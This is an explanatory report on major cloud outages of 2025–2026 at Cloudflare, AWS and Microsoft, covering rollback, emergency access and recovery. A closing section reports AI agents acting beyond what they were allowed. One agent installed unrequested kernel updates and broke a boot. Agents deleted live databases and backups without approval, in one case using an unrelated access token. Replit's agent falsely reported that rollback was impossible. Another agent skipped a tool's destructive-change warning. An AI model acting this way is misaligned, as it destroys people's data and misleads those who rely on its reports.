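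An automated test caught the problem comparatively quickly, at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail, and engineers were on a call by 11:35. But, as at Rogers, nobody knew at first which change to roll back. The file was one of hundreds that Cloudflare generates automatically every day, and the permissions change was in a database that seemed to have little to do with customers' traffic.

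### Who could not log in

Customers manage their Cloudflare settings through a control panel called the dashboard. Its login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human. Turnstile failed along with the traffic software, so customers without an open session could not log in. Those whose programs used access tokens could still change settings through them. Customers with neither could not change their settings, even if they wanted to switch off a rule that was blocking real visitors or send traffic around Cloudflare.

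Dashboard logins were unreliable from 11:30 to 13:10 and again from 14:40 to 15:30. The second period came after the main repair, when a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the dashboard and engineers had to increase its capacity.

Cloudflare's Access product controls who can log in to internal tools. Most new logins through it failed until 13:05, although people already logged in could continue. Cloudflare acknowledged a month later that its security systems had also kept its own employees from tools they needed for the repair, and that circular dependencies had made some internal systems unavailable. It did not name the tools or estimate how much time the engineers lost.

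Cloudflare had a warning five months earlier, when the storage behind Workers KV failed on June 12, 2025. The failure took down Access, Turnstile and parts of the dashboard for 2 hours and 28 minutes, according to *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025). In November, the dashboard still depended on both Workers KV and Turnstile.

Customers who did bypass Cloudflare took a risk, because they also lost its protection. The day after the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves, such as who had approved emergency routing changes and whether there was a plan to undo them. An improvised route can easily become permanent if nobody remembers to close it.

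### Putting the old file back

The first effective step came at about 13:05, when engineers made Workers KV and Access bypass the current traffic software and use an earlier version. That version had the same fault, but the fault did less damage there. Logins began to work again before the engineers had fixed the file.

By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. Several teams tried different repairs, and restoring an earlier version of the file was the fastest. At 14:24 they stopped the system from generating and distributing new files, because it would otherwise have replaced the good file with another bad one within about five minutes. They also confirmed then that the old file worked. They then put it into the distribution queue by hand and forced the traffic software to restart.

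| Stage | Time (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | 11:28–13:37 | 2 h 9 min |
| Testing and sending the old file | 13:37–14:30 | 53 min |
| Restarting the remaining services | 14:30–17:06 | 2 h 36 min |

Better emergency access would probably have shortened the first two stages, but there is no way to tell by how much. False leads also took up a good part of the 2 hours and 9 minutes, and an engineer with perfect access could have followed them too.

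### December 5: an off switch that caused an outage

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare broke part of its network again while releasing a protection against a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Engineers released the protection in stages, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The kill switch took effect worldwide within seconds.

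Nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before. In the older traffic software, it skipped the rule, but other code still tried to read the rule's result and failed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the failure affected about 28% of the web traffic it handles. The mistake had been in the code for years but did not occur in the newer version, which had crashed in November.

Google ended its June 2025 outage with a switch much like this one. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, strongly favors kill switches but points out that any safety feature adds complexity and so can fail in new ways. That is a good reason to test a switch on every kind of rule it might have to disable, and to roll out its use in stages when there is no emergency. Cloudflare was turning off a tool it did not need that day, so it could have waited.

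This time the engineers knew almost at once what they had changed. The fault began at 08:47, automated alarms went off by 08:50, and they reversed the change at 09:11. The reversal took one minute to reach the whole network. Cloudflare wrote that its security systems had slowed this recovery too, which may explain part of the 21 minutes between the alarms and the reversal.

Cloudflare had promised after November to keep single changes from causing such widespread damage, but it had not finished the work. It now stopped all network changes until it had better ways to roll them back.

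### Code Orange: Fail Small

On December 19, 2025, Cloudflare published a repair plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small". A Code Orange takes priority over all other work at the company, which had declared one only once before. Cloudflare aimed to finish most of the work by the end of March 2026 and declared the program complete on May 1.

The largest part of the program deals with how configuration spreads. According to Cloudflare's *Scaling with safety*, the company's existing system for software releases monitors a service's health during a release and, based on the results, continues, pauses or goes back to the old version. Applying it to configuration took each team a lot of work, so few did it consistently. A new tool called Snapstone packages a configuration change and releases it in the same way. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a control setting like the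 one in December.

Gradual release has a security drawback, because new bot detections reach the last customers later than they used to. Cloudflare has not said how long the stages last for the feature file, which it used to refresh every five minutes.

The second part covers configurations that a machine can't use. Cloudflare now wants its systems to "fail stale", which means rejecting the new configuration and keeping the old one. If no old one is available, the system either lets traffic through without the check (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed), depending on what the team responsible for the product has decided in advance. The bot system now fails open, so in the worst case some bots get in.

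Failing stale is perhaps the most valuable of the changes, because each machine goes back to its own stored copy without waiting for an engineer to log in or a central system to send anything. It would have stopped the November outage on every machine, even with all of Cloudflare's internal tools down. But it works only if the machine can detect that the new file is bad. If a file is readable but makes the model misclassify visitors, only a gradual release with good health measurements is likely to catch the problem.

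Cloudflare is also dividing some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. New versions of Workers, which runs customers' programs, go first to a copy that serves only customers who don't pay. Cloudflare released changes this way more than 50 times in one week.

To avoid repeating past mistakes, Cloudflare wrote mandatory engineering rules, and AI reviewers check all of its code against them. One rule bans the programming shortcut that crashed the traffic software in November. Cloudflare believes the rules would have blocked the code behind both outages before release, which is plausible, though the company wrote them already knowing what had gone wrong.

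### Emergency access and its risks

Before the program, only a handful of people at Cloudflare could use emergency "break-glass" access, and it opened only some of the tools they might need. The company reviewed the tools its engineers use to monitor, debug and change live systems. It then built backup ways to authorize people for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and relays. Cloudflare has not named the 18 services, so outsiders can't check whether they include every tool that was out of reach in November.

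Small teams practiced with the new access first. On April 7, 2026, more than 200 employees took part in a drill across the engineering department. Practicing this way is much better than relying on an untried emergency route, such as the rollback procedure that failed in Google's test. But Cloudflare did not publish what the drill simulated, how long people took to get in or what went wrong. Meta has disclosed more about its recovery tests, including several of the odd dependencies they exposed.

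In its original plan, Cloudflare also promised that customers would be able to reach its systems during an outage. Cloudflare did not say in its May 2026 announcement whether customers can now log in to the dashboard when Turnstile is down.

Like Petach's emergency account, this access attracts intruders, and the risk grows with the number of people who can use it. Suppose that each employee has one chance in a thousand of losing control of their account in a given year, and that emergency access grows from 5 people to 200 (all invented figures). The chance that an intruder gets hold of at least one of these accounts within a year is

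5 people: 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

200 people: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Cloudflare could require a second person's approval for emergency access, so that a stolen account alone isn't enough to get in. It could also make a stolen account less useful by letting the extra privileges expire after an hour and sounding an alarm whenever anyone uses them. The approval and the alarm must work during an outage too, or they become another circular dependency.

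Cloudflare has published little about the limits on its own emergency access, except that break-glass access is reserved for certain employees and serious incidents. Cloudflare promised in its plan that faster access would still meet its security requirements, and the backup routes do appear to check users' identities. The company has not said how many people can now use these routes, whether anyone else must approve their use, or how it records what they do. Keeping some of this secret is sensible because the details would help an attacker, but customers have to trust Cloudflare that the wider access is safe.

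Facebook had decided that tighter security was worth slow recovery from rare outages. Cloudflare now gives more weight to fast recovery, which makes sense for a company whose customers' websites go down with it.

### What happened in 2026

Cloudflare's first serious outage of 2026 came from its repair program. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks through BGP. Employees had always removed these addresses by hand when a customer asked. Cloudflare considered this risky, so it wrote software to remove them automatically.

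On February 20, the program queried a central database for the addresses awaiting deletion but left one value in the query blank. The database software treated this as a request for all addresses, and the program began to delete them. Over the next 50 minutes, it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks, according to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026). At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in just over three hours.

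An engineer found the program and stopped it at 18:46 UTC. The dashboard was working, and from 19:19 Cloudflare advised customers to re-announce their addresses themselves. In November, many of them could not have logged in to do this. But the February fault did not involve the login system, so it did not test whether Cloudflare had removed the old dependency.

About 800 blocks were back by around 20:30. The other 300 took longer because the program had also deleted the settings that linked those addresses to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to send the settings to every machine again. They finished at 23:03, more than four hours after they had stopped the program. Cloudflare was building a system that would save snapshots of this data and restore them quickly, but it was not yet in use. The company also planned a circuit breaker to halt changes automatically when too many addresses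 disappear at once.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a change meant to improve reliability contributed to the outage. People deleting addresses by hand can also make errors, so this does not make the program a mistake. But a person who deletes the wrong block will probably notice before deleting many more.

Since the program ended in May, no known Cloudflare outage has combined a faulty worldwide change with locked-out engineers. A major incident on June 22 involved no change to roll back. Cloudflare traced it to a cut fiber-optic cable in eastern North America and moved traffic to other lines, as Pingoru's *Cloudflare incident* (2026) records.

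The dashboard has continued to fail. It was down for about three hours on March 11, during the program, according to IsDown's *issues with Cloudflare Dashboard* (2026), and for over an hour on July 31, according to IsDown's *Cloudflare API Availability Reduced Availability* (2026). Customers in the European Union had trouble with it on November 20, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues in EU region* (2026). Websites stayed up each time because the fault was in the control plane, but a customer who had just made a bad change could not have used the dashboard to reverse it while it was down. BTW Media, describing what appears to be the July fault, notes that a company can lose critical minutes if it needs to fix its own site during such an outage.

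The program's effect is hard to judge from the number of incidents. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) lists between 78 and 101 incidents a month from April to October 2026, with no clear decline, but most of the recent ones were minor, such as slow connections in one city. Pingoru began counting in April, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

On September 16, a misconfigured release disrupted Hyperdrive, a service that connects customers' programs to their databases. The disruption affected only some customers' connections but lasted two hours, according to Pingoru. If Hyperdrive's releases went through the new gradual process, it limited the damage as intended, but the automatic rollback was either slow or did not start.

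## Amazon DynamoDB 2025 and Microsoft 365 2026: faults that automatic repair and rollback could not undo

Cloudflare's engineers ended the November 2025 outage by restoring an old file. Amazon's engineers a month earlier and Microsoft's a year later had no recent release to roll back. At Amazon, the automation that maintains DNS records deleted one that was in use and then could not write a new one. At Microsoft, the faulty change was so old that the usual ways of reversing it were too slow. The main problem in both outages was that the repair systems could not handle the fault, rather than a severed connection as at Facebook and Rogers.

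### How Amazon's automation deleted a record in use

Many companies, and many of Amazon's own services, keep their data in DynamoDB, a database run by AWS. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, which directs them to load balancers, machines that spread requests over servers. The set of load balancers keeps changing, so AWS uses software to constantly update DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records.

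That software has two parts. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each name and the share of traffic each should get. The Enactor copies the plan into Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently at separate sites, so the others can continue if one fails.

On the night of October 19, 2025, two of these copies interfered with each other. The table shows the sequence that AWS described, with invented plan numbers.

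| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in DynamoDB's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes plan 100, checks that it is newer than plan 99, then runs into delays | | 99 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying other records | Applies plan 110 to every record | 110 |
| 3 | Reaches DynamoDB's record and writes plan 100 | Begins to clean up old plans | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 because of its age | none |

The slow Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. That check was out of date by the time the Enactor reached the main DynamoDB record for Northern Virginia, so the Enactor overwrote a newer plan with a much older one. The fast Enactor's cleanup then deleted the older plan, which removed every address from the record. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in that region got no address.

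Normally the next plan would have corrected the record. But an Enactor works by replacing the current plan with a new one, and the current plan no longer existed. This left the system in an inconsistent state, in which none of the three Enactors could apply any later plan. AWS does not give the exact reason, but perhaps each new plan had to refer to the one it was replacing. The Planner may well have kept producing correct plans.

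The three Enactors could not take over from one another because the damage was in data they shared. Running several at once had also made the race possible, since a single Enactor would have finished each plan before starting the next.

AWS had designed the Enactor to depend on as few other systems as possible, so that it could help with recovery in any situation. This design protects well against a circular dependency like the one at Rogers, but it doesn't help when automation that is running and connected can't process the data it finds. A small safeguard might have helped more, such as having the Enactor compare the plans again just before writing each record, or having the cleanup refuse to delete a plan in use.

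### Repairing the record by hand

Engineers had to correct the record themselves. The database outage lasted 2 hours and 52 minutes:

| Stage | Time (Pacific) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the outage to DNS | 11:48–12:38 | 50 min |
| Getting internal tools working | 12:38–1:15 | 37 min |
| Restoring all DNS information | 1:15–2:25 | 1 h 10 min |
| Waiting for stored copies of old records to expire | 2:25–2:40 | 15 min |

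The second stage points to a circular dependency. The engineers first had to apply temporary fixes that let some internal services reach DynamoDB again, which repaired tools they needed for the rest of the work. Some of these tools, which AWS does not name, evidently relied on the database. The 37 minutes are about a fifth of the database outage, and broken tools may also have slowed the diagnosis.

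Many customers could not sign in to the AWS control panel until 1:25 a.m. Customers who kept a second copy of their database in another region could still use it, but changes from Northern Virginia reached it late.

The knock-on failures lasted much longer than the database outage. AWS could not launch new virtual servers normally until 1:50 p.m., and faulty health checks disrupted some load balancers until 2:09 p.m. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, which supports AWS's advice to keep spares running.

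AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide. It promised to fix the race before switching them on again and to add protections against applying incorrect plans. Switching off the automation was safe but had a drawback, because DynamoDB's records still have to change whenever load balancers fail or AWS adds capacity.

### Microsoft 365: a defect from July

Users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, reach their mailboxes through gateway servers. In July 2026, Microsoft released an update built specifically for these servers. Constantin, citing the company's preliminary account of the outage, reported that the update passed load testing and ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months.

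The July update contained a defect in its use of locks. A lock lets only one of a server's processor cores change a shared piece of data at a time, while the others wait. Under heavy traffic, the defect could cause so much competition for a lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory.

The problem is worse on newer machines because they have more cores. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores. That is usually cautious, since weaker machines run out of capacity first, but here it hid the defect.

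In its final report, published on November 20, Microsoft named three conditions that exposed the defect on November 12: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. In its preliminary report, published on November 15, Microsoft had said that almost 14% of total capacity was missing but attributed the loss to an unrelated issue from the day before the incident. The correction makes the loss look more avoidable, because a company can choose when to do maintenance.

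Microsoft maintains that the gateways could normally have handled all three conditions at once. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online uses, so ordinary Windows computers were not affected. *Microsoft outage* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports a similar argument from the company's executives, who said each factor might have been easy to resolve alone.

The impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 UTC the next day. Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours later, after monitoring the service and clearing delayed email, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

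Some customers were without email for only part of the outage. Redmond (2026) reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that messages began to reach his organization again after nearly 18 hours.

### Why restarted servers failed again

When a gateway server stopped responding, the service automatically redirected its traffic to the others, a process called failover. All the servers had the same defect, much like Optus's routers, so failover pushed more of them past their limit. Within two hours, the share of unresponsive servers peaked at more than 80%. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) lists automated failover among the contributors to the outage.

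An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose that there are 100 gateway servers, that a sound server can handle 1,000 connections a second, and that the defect makes a server freeze at 750. Normal traffic is 60,000 connections a second, or 600 for each server. With 14 servers out for maintenance, the other 86 get about 698 each, which is still safe. If Teams and the busy hour then add 10% to the traffic, each server gets

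66,000 ÷ 86 ≈ 767 connections a second

and servers begin to freeze. Without the maintenance, each would have received 660. Without the defect, 767 would have been harmless. Once a few servers have frozen, the rest get more traffic and freeze sooner.

Restarting does not reverse this process. If 20 servers come back while the others are down, each faces

66,000 ÷ 20 = 3,300 connections a second

which is more than four times the load at which it freezes. Even servers without the defect would fail, because they can handle only 1,000. The engineers would need to bring back at least 66 repaired servers together, or turn most of the traffic away at first. The real load on a returning server may have been heavier still, since programs that can't connect usually keep trying.

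Waiting traffic overwhelmed Microsoft's servers again as soon as they came back online, and the company acknowledged that it had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. Restoring the missing capacity or moving the Teams traffic elsewhere might have prevented the outage, but neither would have been enough once most of the gateways were down.

Microsoft, or its automation, evidently still had enough access to restart at least some of the servers, because they repeatedly came back online. But a server with no spare processing power or memory may be unable to install an update, so the engineers may have needed to restart servers and keep traffic away from them long enough to repair them.

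Facebook's engineers avoided a second collapse in 2021 by raising the load gradually. Amazon's engineers faced a similar problem after they repaired DynamoDB. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must check in with each one every few minutes, and it had missed so many checks during the outage that it could not catch up. Its attempts expired before they finished, and each one that expired added more work to the queue.

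AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines. The system had caught up by 5:28. The restarts worked because they emptied the queue, which was on the machines. Microsoft's waiting traffic presumably came from users' phones and computers and from other mail servers, so restarting a gateway did not reduce it.

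AWS later promised to limit incoming work based on queue length. A similar limit on Microsoft's gateways would have turned many users away at first, but the servers could have stayed up and served the rest.

Email outages also create a backlog, because a mail server that can't deliver a message keeps it and tries again later. Clearing that backlog can take hours or days after the fault is fixed (Fortune, *Microsoft’s Outlook outage didn’t end when it was fixed*, 2026).

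Microsoft said it eventually delivered all queued business email. But some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and the senders received failure notices, according to a Neowin article quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Repairing the gateways could not recover those messages, so the senders had to send them again. The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery.

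### A change too old to roll back

Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive vice president responsible for Copilot, agents and platform, explained why the company did not simply reverse the July update. Because the defect was several months old, he wrote, "our normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags were unable to quickly revert the change". Flighting is Microsoft's term for a staged rollout. He did not explain why each method failed, but how they normally work suggests some reasons.

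Rollback is easiest when the faulty change is the latest one. Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft had installed three more updates on the gateways since July. Returning the servers to their June version would have removed those updates too, including any security fixes, and might have broken other programs that had come to depend on them. Removing only the July change would have left a combination of old and new code that nobody had tested.

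A staged rollout helps only while a change is spreading. By November the July update had been running worldwide for months, so there may have been no gateways left on the old code to take over the traffic. The defect also appeared only under an unusual load, which did not occur during the rollout. Google's faulty quota check had passed through a staged rollout in 2025 for much the same reason.

A feature flag can turn off a single piece of code without disturbing later changes, so it was probably the most promising of the three methods. But it works only if developers put a flag around that code and keep the old version behind it. Developers often remove flags once a change seems safe, because every flag makes a program harder to test. Ten flags that can each be on or off allow

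2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations

and no company tests them all. Even so, keeping a flag for a year seems worthwhile for a few changes to equipment that nearly all traffic passes through, provided that engineers test it regularly.

An old change is also harder to find, because engineers tend to suspect recent ones first. On November 12, the most recent changes were the maintenance and the shift of Teams traffic. Both had contributed to the overload, but reversing them would not have removed the defect.

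Microsoft's engineers eventually wrote and installed a new update that returned the affected part of Windows to its previous behavior. This reversed the July change, but without the speed that makes rollback valuable. Instead of restoring a stored version, the engineers had to understand the defect, write and check new code, and install it on servers that kept failing under load.

### Code Red and the one-hour target

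Microsoft declared a "Code Red", its highest level of urgency, to fix the weaknesses the outage had revealed. Jason Henderson, the president of the division responsible, called the outage the most disruptive for customers in Exchange Online's history. Castro (2026), in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*, quotes Anish Agarwal, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that such a declaration freezes unrelated engineering projects.

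The company now aims to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour, according to Inquisitr's *Microsoft sets one-hour global recovery target after 24-hour outage* (2026), which relies on internal memos that Reuters reviewed. Lamanna described the outage as about ten years' worth of acceptable failures. If he meant hours of downtime, Microsoft's allowance is roughly

24 hours ÷ 10 years = 2.4 hours a year

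and two worldwide incidents a year would fit within it if each lasted an hour.

One of the memos helps explain why the engineers needed so much longer in November. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, reports that Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, compared their situation to a "fog of war". The diagnostic data they needed was scattered across internal systems, and they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats while trying to work out what was happening.

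Teams was one of the services affected by the outage, so using it for the repair was risky. The number of messages shows that it still worked for many of the engineers. Unlike the Facebook employees who lost Workplace in 2021, they could still talk to each other, but they could easily miss important information among so many messages in so many places.

Microsoft plans to use more AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own, to help engineers diagnose faults and sort through data faster. Agents suit the problem Silver described because they can search several sets of records at once and compare a failing server with thousands of others, which would take a person far longer. They might also find an old change that engineers would not think to suspect.

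Faster diagnosis could shorten an outage like November's considerably, but it would not by itself bring one under an hour. After finding the cause, engineers would still have to stop the waiting traffic from overwhelming the servers and deliver a fix. Microsoft's first notice to customers also came about 20 minutes after widespread impact began, a third of the one-hour target, although engineers can start work before the company notifies anyone. Microsoft plans to improve its automatic notices by the end of 2026.

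Delivering a fix may be harder than diagnosing the fault. Radar Digital's *Microsoft declares Code Red after Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that, according to the memos, an urgent fix in another incident took up to six days to spread worldwide. This is weak evidence about the gateways, because Radar Digital is a small news site and the other fix may have faced different obstacles. But if Microsoft's urgent fixes can take days to arrive, better diagnosis alone will not bring recovery down to one hour.

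The target is more realistic if Microsoft can restore service before it repairs the defect. For example, it could admit only as much traffic as the healthy servers can handle, or divide the gateways into groups so that a failure in one group does not send its traffic to all the others. Castro reports that Microsoft plans changes to contain failures more quickly. According to 365Fanatic, some of the improvements in the final report will continue into 2027, and others have no date yet.

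The new diagnostic agents also need their own recovery path. The November outage disrupted Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, along with email. If the agents rely on the same gateways or login systems as the services they investigate, they could fail when engineers need them. Microsoft could avoid this by running the agents and storing copies of the diagnostic data on separate equipment.

Microsoft said that AI agents did not cause the November outage, but Landymore questions the plan because agents have contributed to serious incidents at Meta and Amazon. This objection is weaker for agents that can only read diagnostic data, since the worst they can do directly is mislead the engineers or slow down the systems they query. It is much stronger if Microsoft also lets agents change live systems to meet the one-hour target.

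## AI agents that damaged the means of undoing their own work

Microsoft's planned diagnostic agents are only allowed to read data, but many AI agents can also run commands. A language model writes a command, a program called a wrapper runs it and returns the output, and the model then writes the next command. This can repeat every few seconds without anyone stepping in. Whoever started the agent has usually approved the task but not each command.

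An AI agent with administrator rights can change start-up settings, passwords, firewall rules or backups. It may also be working over the only connection to the machine, and one wrong setting can close that connection. Steve Yegge, a programmer, gave an agent access to his live systems on Google's cloud. The agent "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network", he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2025).

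When an agent runs a command, the old version is not saved and the change is not rolled out in stages unless somebody has set this up. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 344 verified cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of which involved no attacker. The cases come from public reports, so the true number is probably higher.

### A desktop that would not start

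On September 29, 2024, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wanted to log in to a desktop computer on his own network but didn't know its address. He asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to find the computer and connect to it. He published the log as *agent_log.txt* under his username, bshlgrs (2024). The agent did both, then went on to look over the system, where it found a long list of available updates and began to install them, including a new version of the Linux kernel.

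Shlegeris had not asked for updates, but his standing instructions told the agent to continue without help where it could and not to ask before installing software. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* reports that his user account also gave the agent full control of the desktop. In a post quoted by Neowin, he said he had walked away and come back ten minutes later. What he saw amused him, so he let the agent continue.

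Two restarts caused the damage. While the update was still setting up the new kernel, the model wrote a message that advised waiting and gave the command for restarting afterward. The wrapper apparently ran that command at once. The desktop came back on its old kernel because the boot menu did not list the new one yet. The agent then added the new kernel to the menu by rebuilding it and restarted the desktop again, but the desktop did not come back.

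The cause may have been a missing start-up image, a file that Ubuntu Linux normally needs to open its disk. When the agent rebuilt the menu, the logged output listed no image for the new kernel, probably because the first restart had interrupted the update before it could create one. The old kernel, which the desktop had been running minutes earlier, was still on the disk with its image. But the agent could reach the desktop only by remote login, which requires a running computer. It ended by advising Shlegeris to go to the machine, where he could probably have chosen the old kernel from the menu. The log does not include a repair time.

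### Replit: a working undo and a false report

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with an agent from Replit, a service for writing and running programs. After about nine days of working with him, the agent deleted the app's live database of business executives, according to an article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had not approved the deletion. He had declared a freeze on changes, and his instructions to the agent included "No more changes without explicit permission", Analytics India Magazine reports.

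The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. Lemkin reported the deletion in a July 18 post reproduced by The Stack, and the recovery in a July 19 post quoted by the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin credited the rollback in his post.

The Replit case is a counterexample, because the agent deleted the data but left the means of recovery intact. Lemkin could still have lost his database if he had believed the false report and started to rebuild. Analytics India Magazine repeated the report as fact. A language model can give a confident answer about backups without checking whether any exist, so the provider's documentation is a better guide. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback included database changes.

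The rollback may have worked because Replit had not yet separated development databases from live ones, the same weakness that allowed the deletion. Replit's documentation described rollbacks as affecting the development environment, where programmers try things out. The company separated the databases after the incident, which should stop an agent in development from deleting live data but also means that a development rollback no longer restores live data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can now return a live database to an earlier point in time, within the last seven days on one of the company's plans.

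### Snapshots deleted along with the database

On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a website to AWS. The agent used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. Grigorev already used Terraform for DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

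Grigorev had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform began to create duplicates of equipment that already existed. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across, and the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then said it would finish the cleanup with the destroy command, which would be "cleaner and simpler". That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he did not stop it. But the old state file also listed the course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work, so the command would delete that too.

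The command deleted the database and its automatic snapshots. Grigorev could see a record of a snapshot from 2 a.m. that day, but he could not open it. He paid for faster support, and about 90 minutes after the deletion, AWS staff found a snapshot he could not see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traced the incident to the setup mistake on the new computer. That mistake explains why the agent deleted the wrong equipment, but not why the backups disappeared too. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, blamed himself for letting an agent run Terraform and for relying on backups he had never fully tested.

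### PocketOS: nine seconds and three days

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. On April 24, 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS in a test environment. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds. Nobody had asked for or approved the deletion.

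The volume held the live database. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

Tom's Hardware reports that Crane announced on April 27, about three days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway's engineers used.

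Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to reverse the decision, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same request directly. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left enough time to reverse the deletion. Railway has since applied the delay to requests from programs and to the deletion of backups.

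Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know it could delete a volume. He complained that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab answered that Railway had narrower tokens, although it had not made it obvious which one to choose. But the narrower tokens he describes limit which projects a program can reach without limiting what it can do there. Crane's complaint is therefore partly right, since a token for managing the live site's domain names could presumably still have deleted the live volume.

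Crane also published the agent's written "confession", which lists the rules it broke. The deletion is not in doubt, but the confession is weak evidence of its cause, because the model wrote it afterward in answer to a question, and Replit's agent had been wrong about something much easier to check.

Shlegeris's, Grigorev's and Crane's agents all did their worst damage while fixing smaller problems: an unused kernel, duplicate equipment and a mismatched credential. Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and can make things worse. People can also make things worse by carrying on, but an agent can do it much faster.

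### Backups the agent could reach

Grigorev and Crane both had backups, but in each case the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups or put them out of the customer's reach. A copy on a second disk protects against a worn-out disk, but an agent can still delete that copy if its credentials allow it.

Both men recovered their data because the provider happened to have a copy they could not see. Customers can't rely on such a copy, because they can't test it or restore it without the provider's staff, and may not even know it exists.

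Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program takes 20 to 30 minutes to build a new database from the latest backup, then runs a simple query on it. This test should reveal a broken backup within a day. He also switched on deletion protection, which blocks deletion of the database, but he acknowledges that a command can turn the protection off. An agent with his credentials could run that command.

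Agents can get around safeguards against destructive changes. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a case in which an agent asked to add one field deleted 87 live tables. Prisma's tool blocks a destructive change when nobody is there to confirm it, but the error message named the option that skips the warning. A person might stop at that message, but an agent trying to finish its task may add the option.

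Write-once backups are harder to get around. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* describes copies that no user or agent, including the account's administrator, can change or delete. Snowflake, a data storage company, is describing its own product, but the principle is sound because no one can use a stolen or misused password to remove such a copy. But the owner can't remove it either, so they have to pay for the storage and may struggle to comply when a customer asks them to erase personal data.

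### Building undo into the agent

Researchers have also tried to make agents' work reversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability. Most of the systems it covers cannot return to a known good state after an agent acts on bad information.

One method, described in *Parallax* (2026), is to have a component copy a file, setting or database before an agent overwrites or deletes it. The paper concludes that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible. That is too strong unless the copies are out of the agent's reach, which they were not at PocketOS.

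The agent's memory has to match the restored files, or the agent may carry on as if the undone work were still there. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps notes on the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rewinding only the conversation doesn't reverse changes to files or requests already sent. Rewinding may also leave data from an abandoned step on the model's server. In 25 of 63 audited cases, such data changed a later decision, even though the text of that step was no longer in the conversation.

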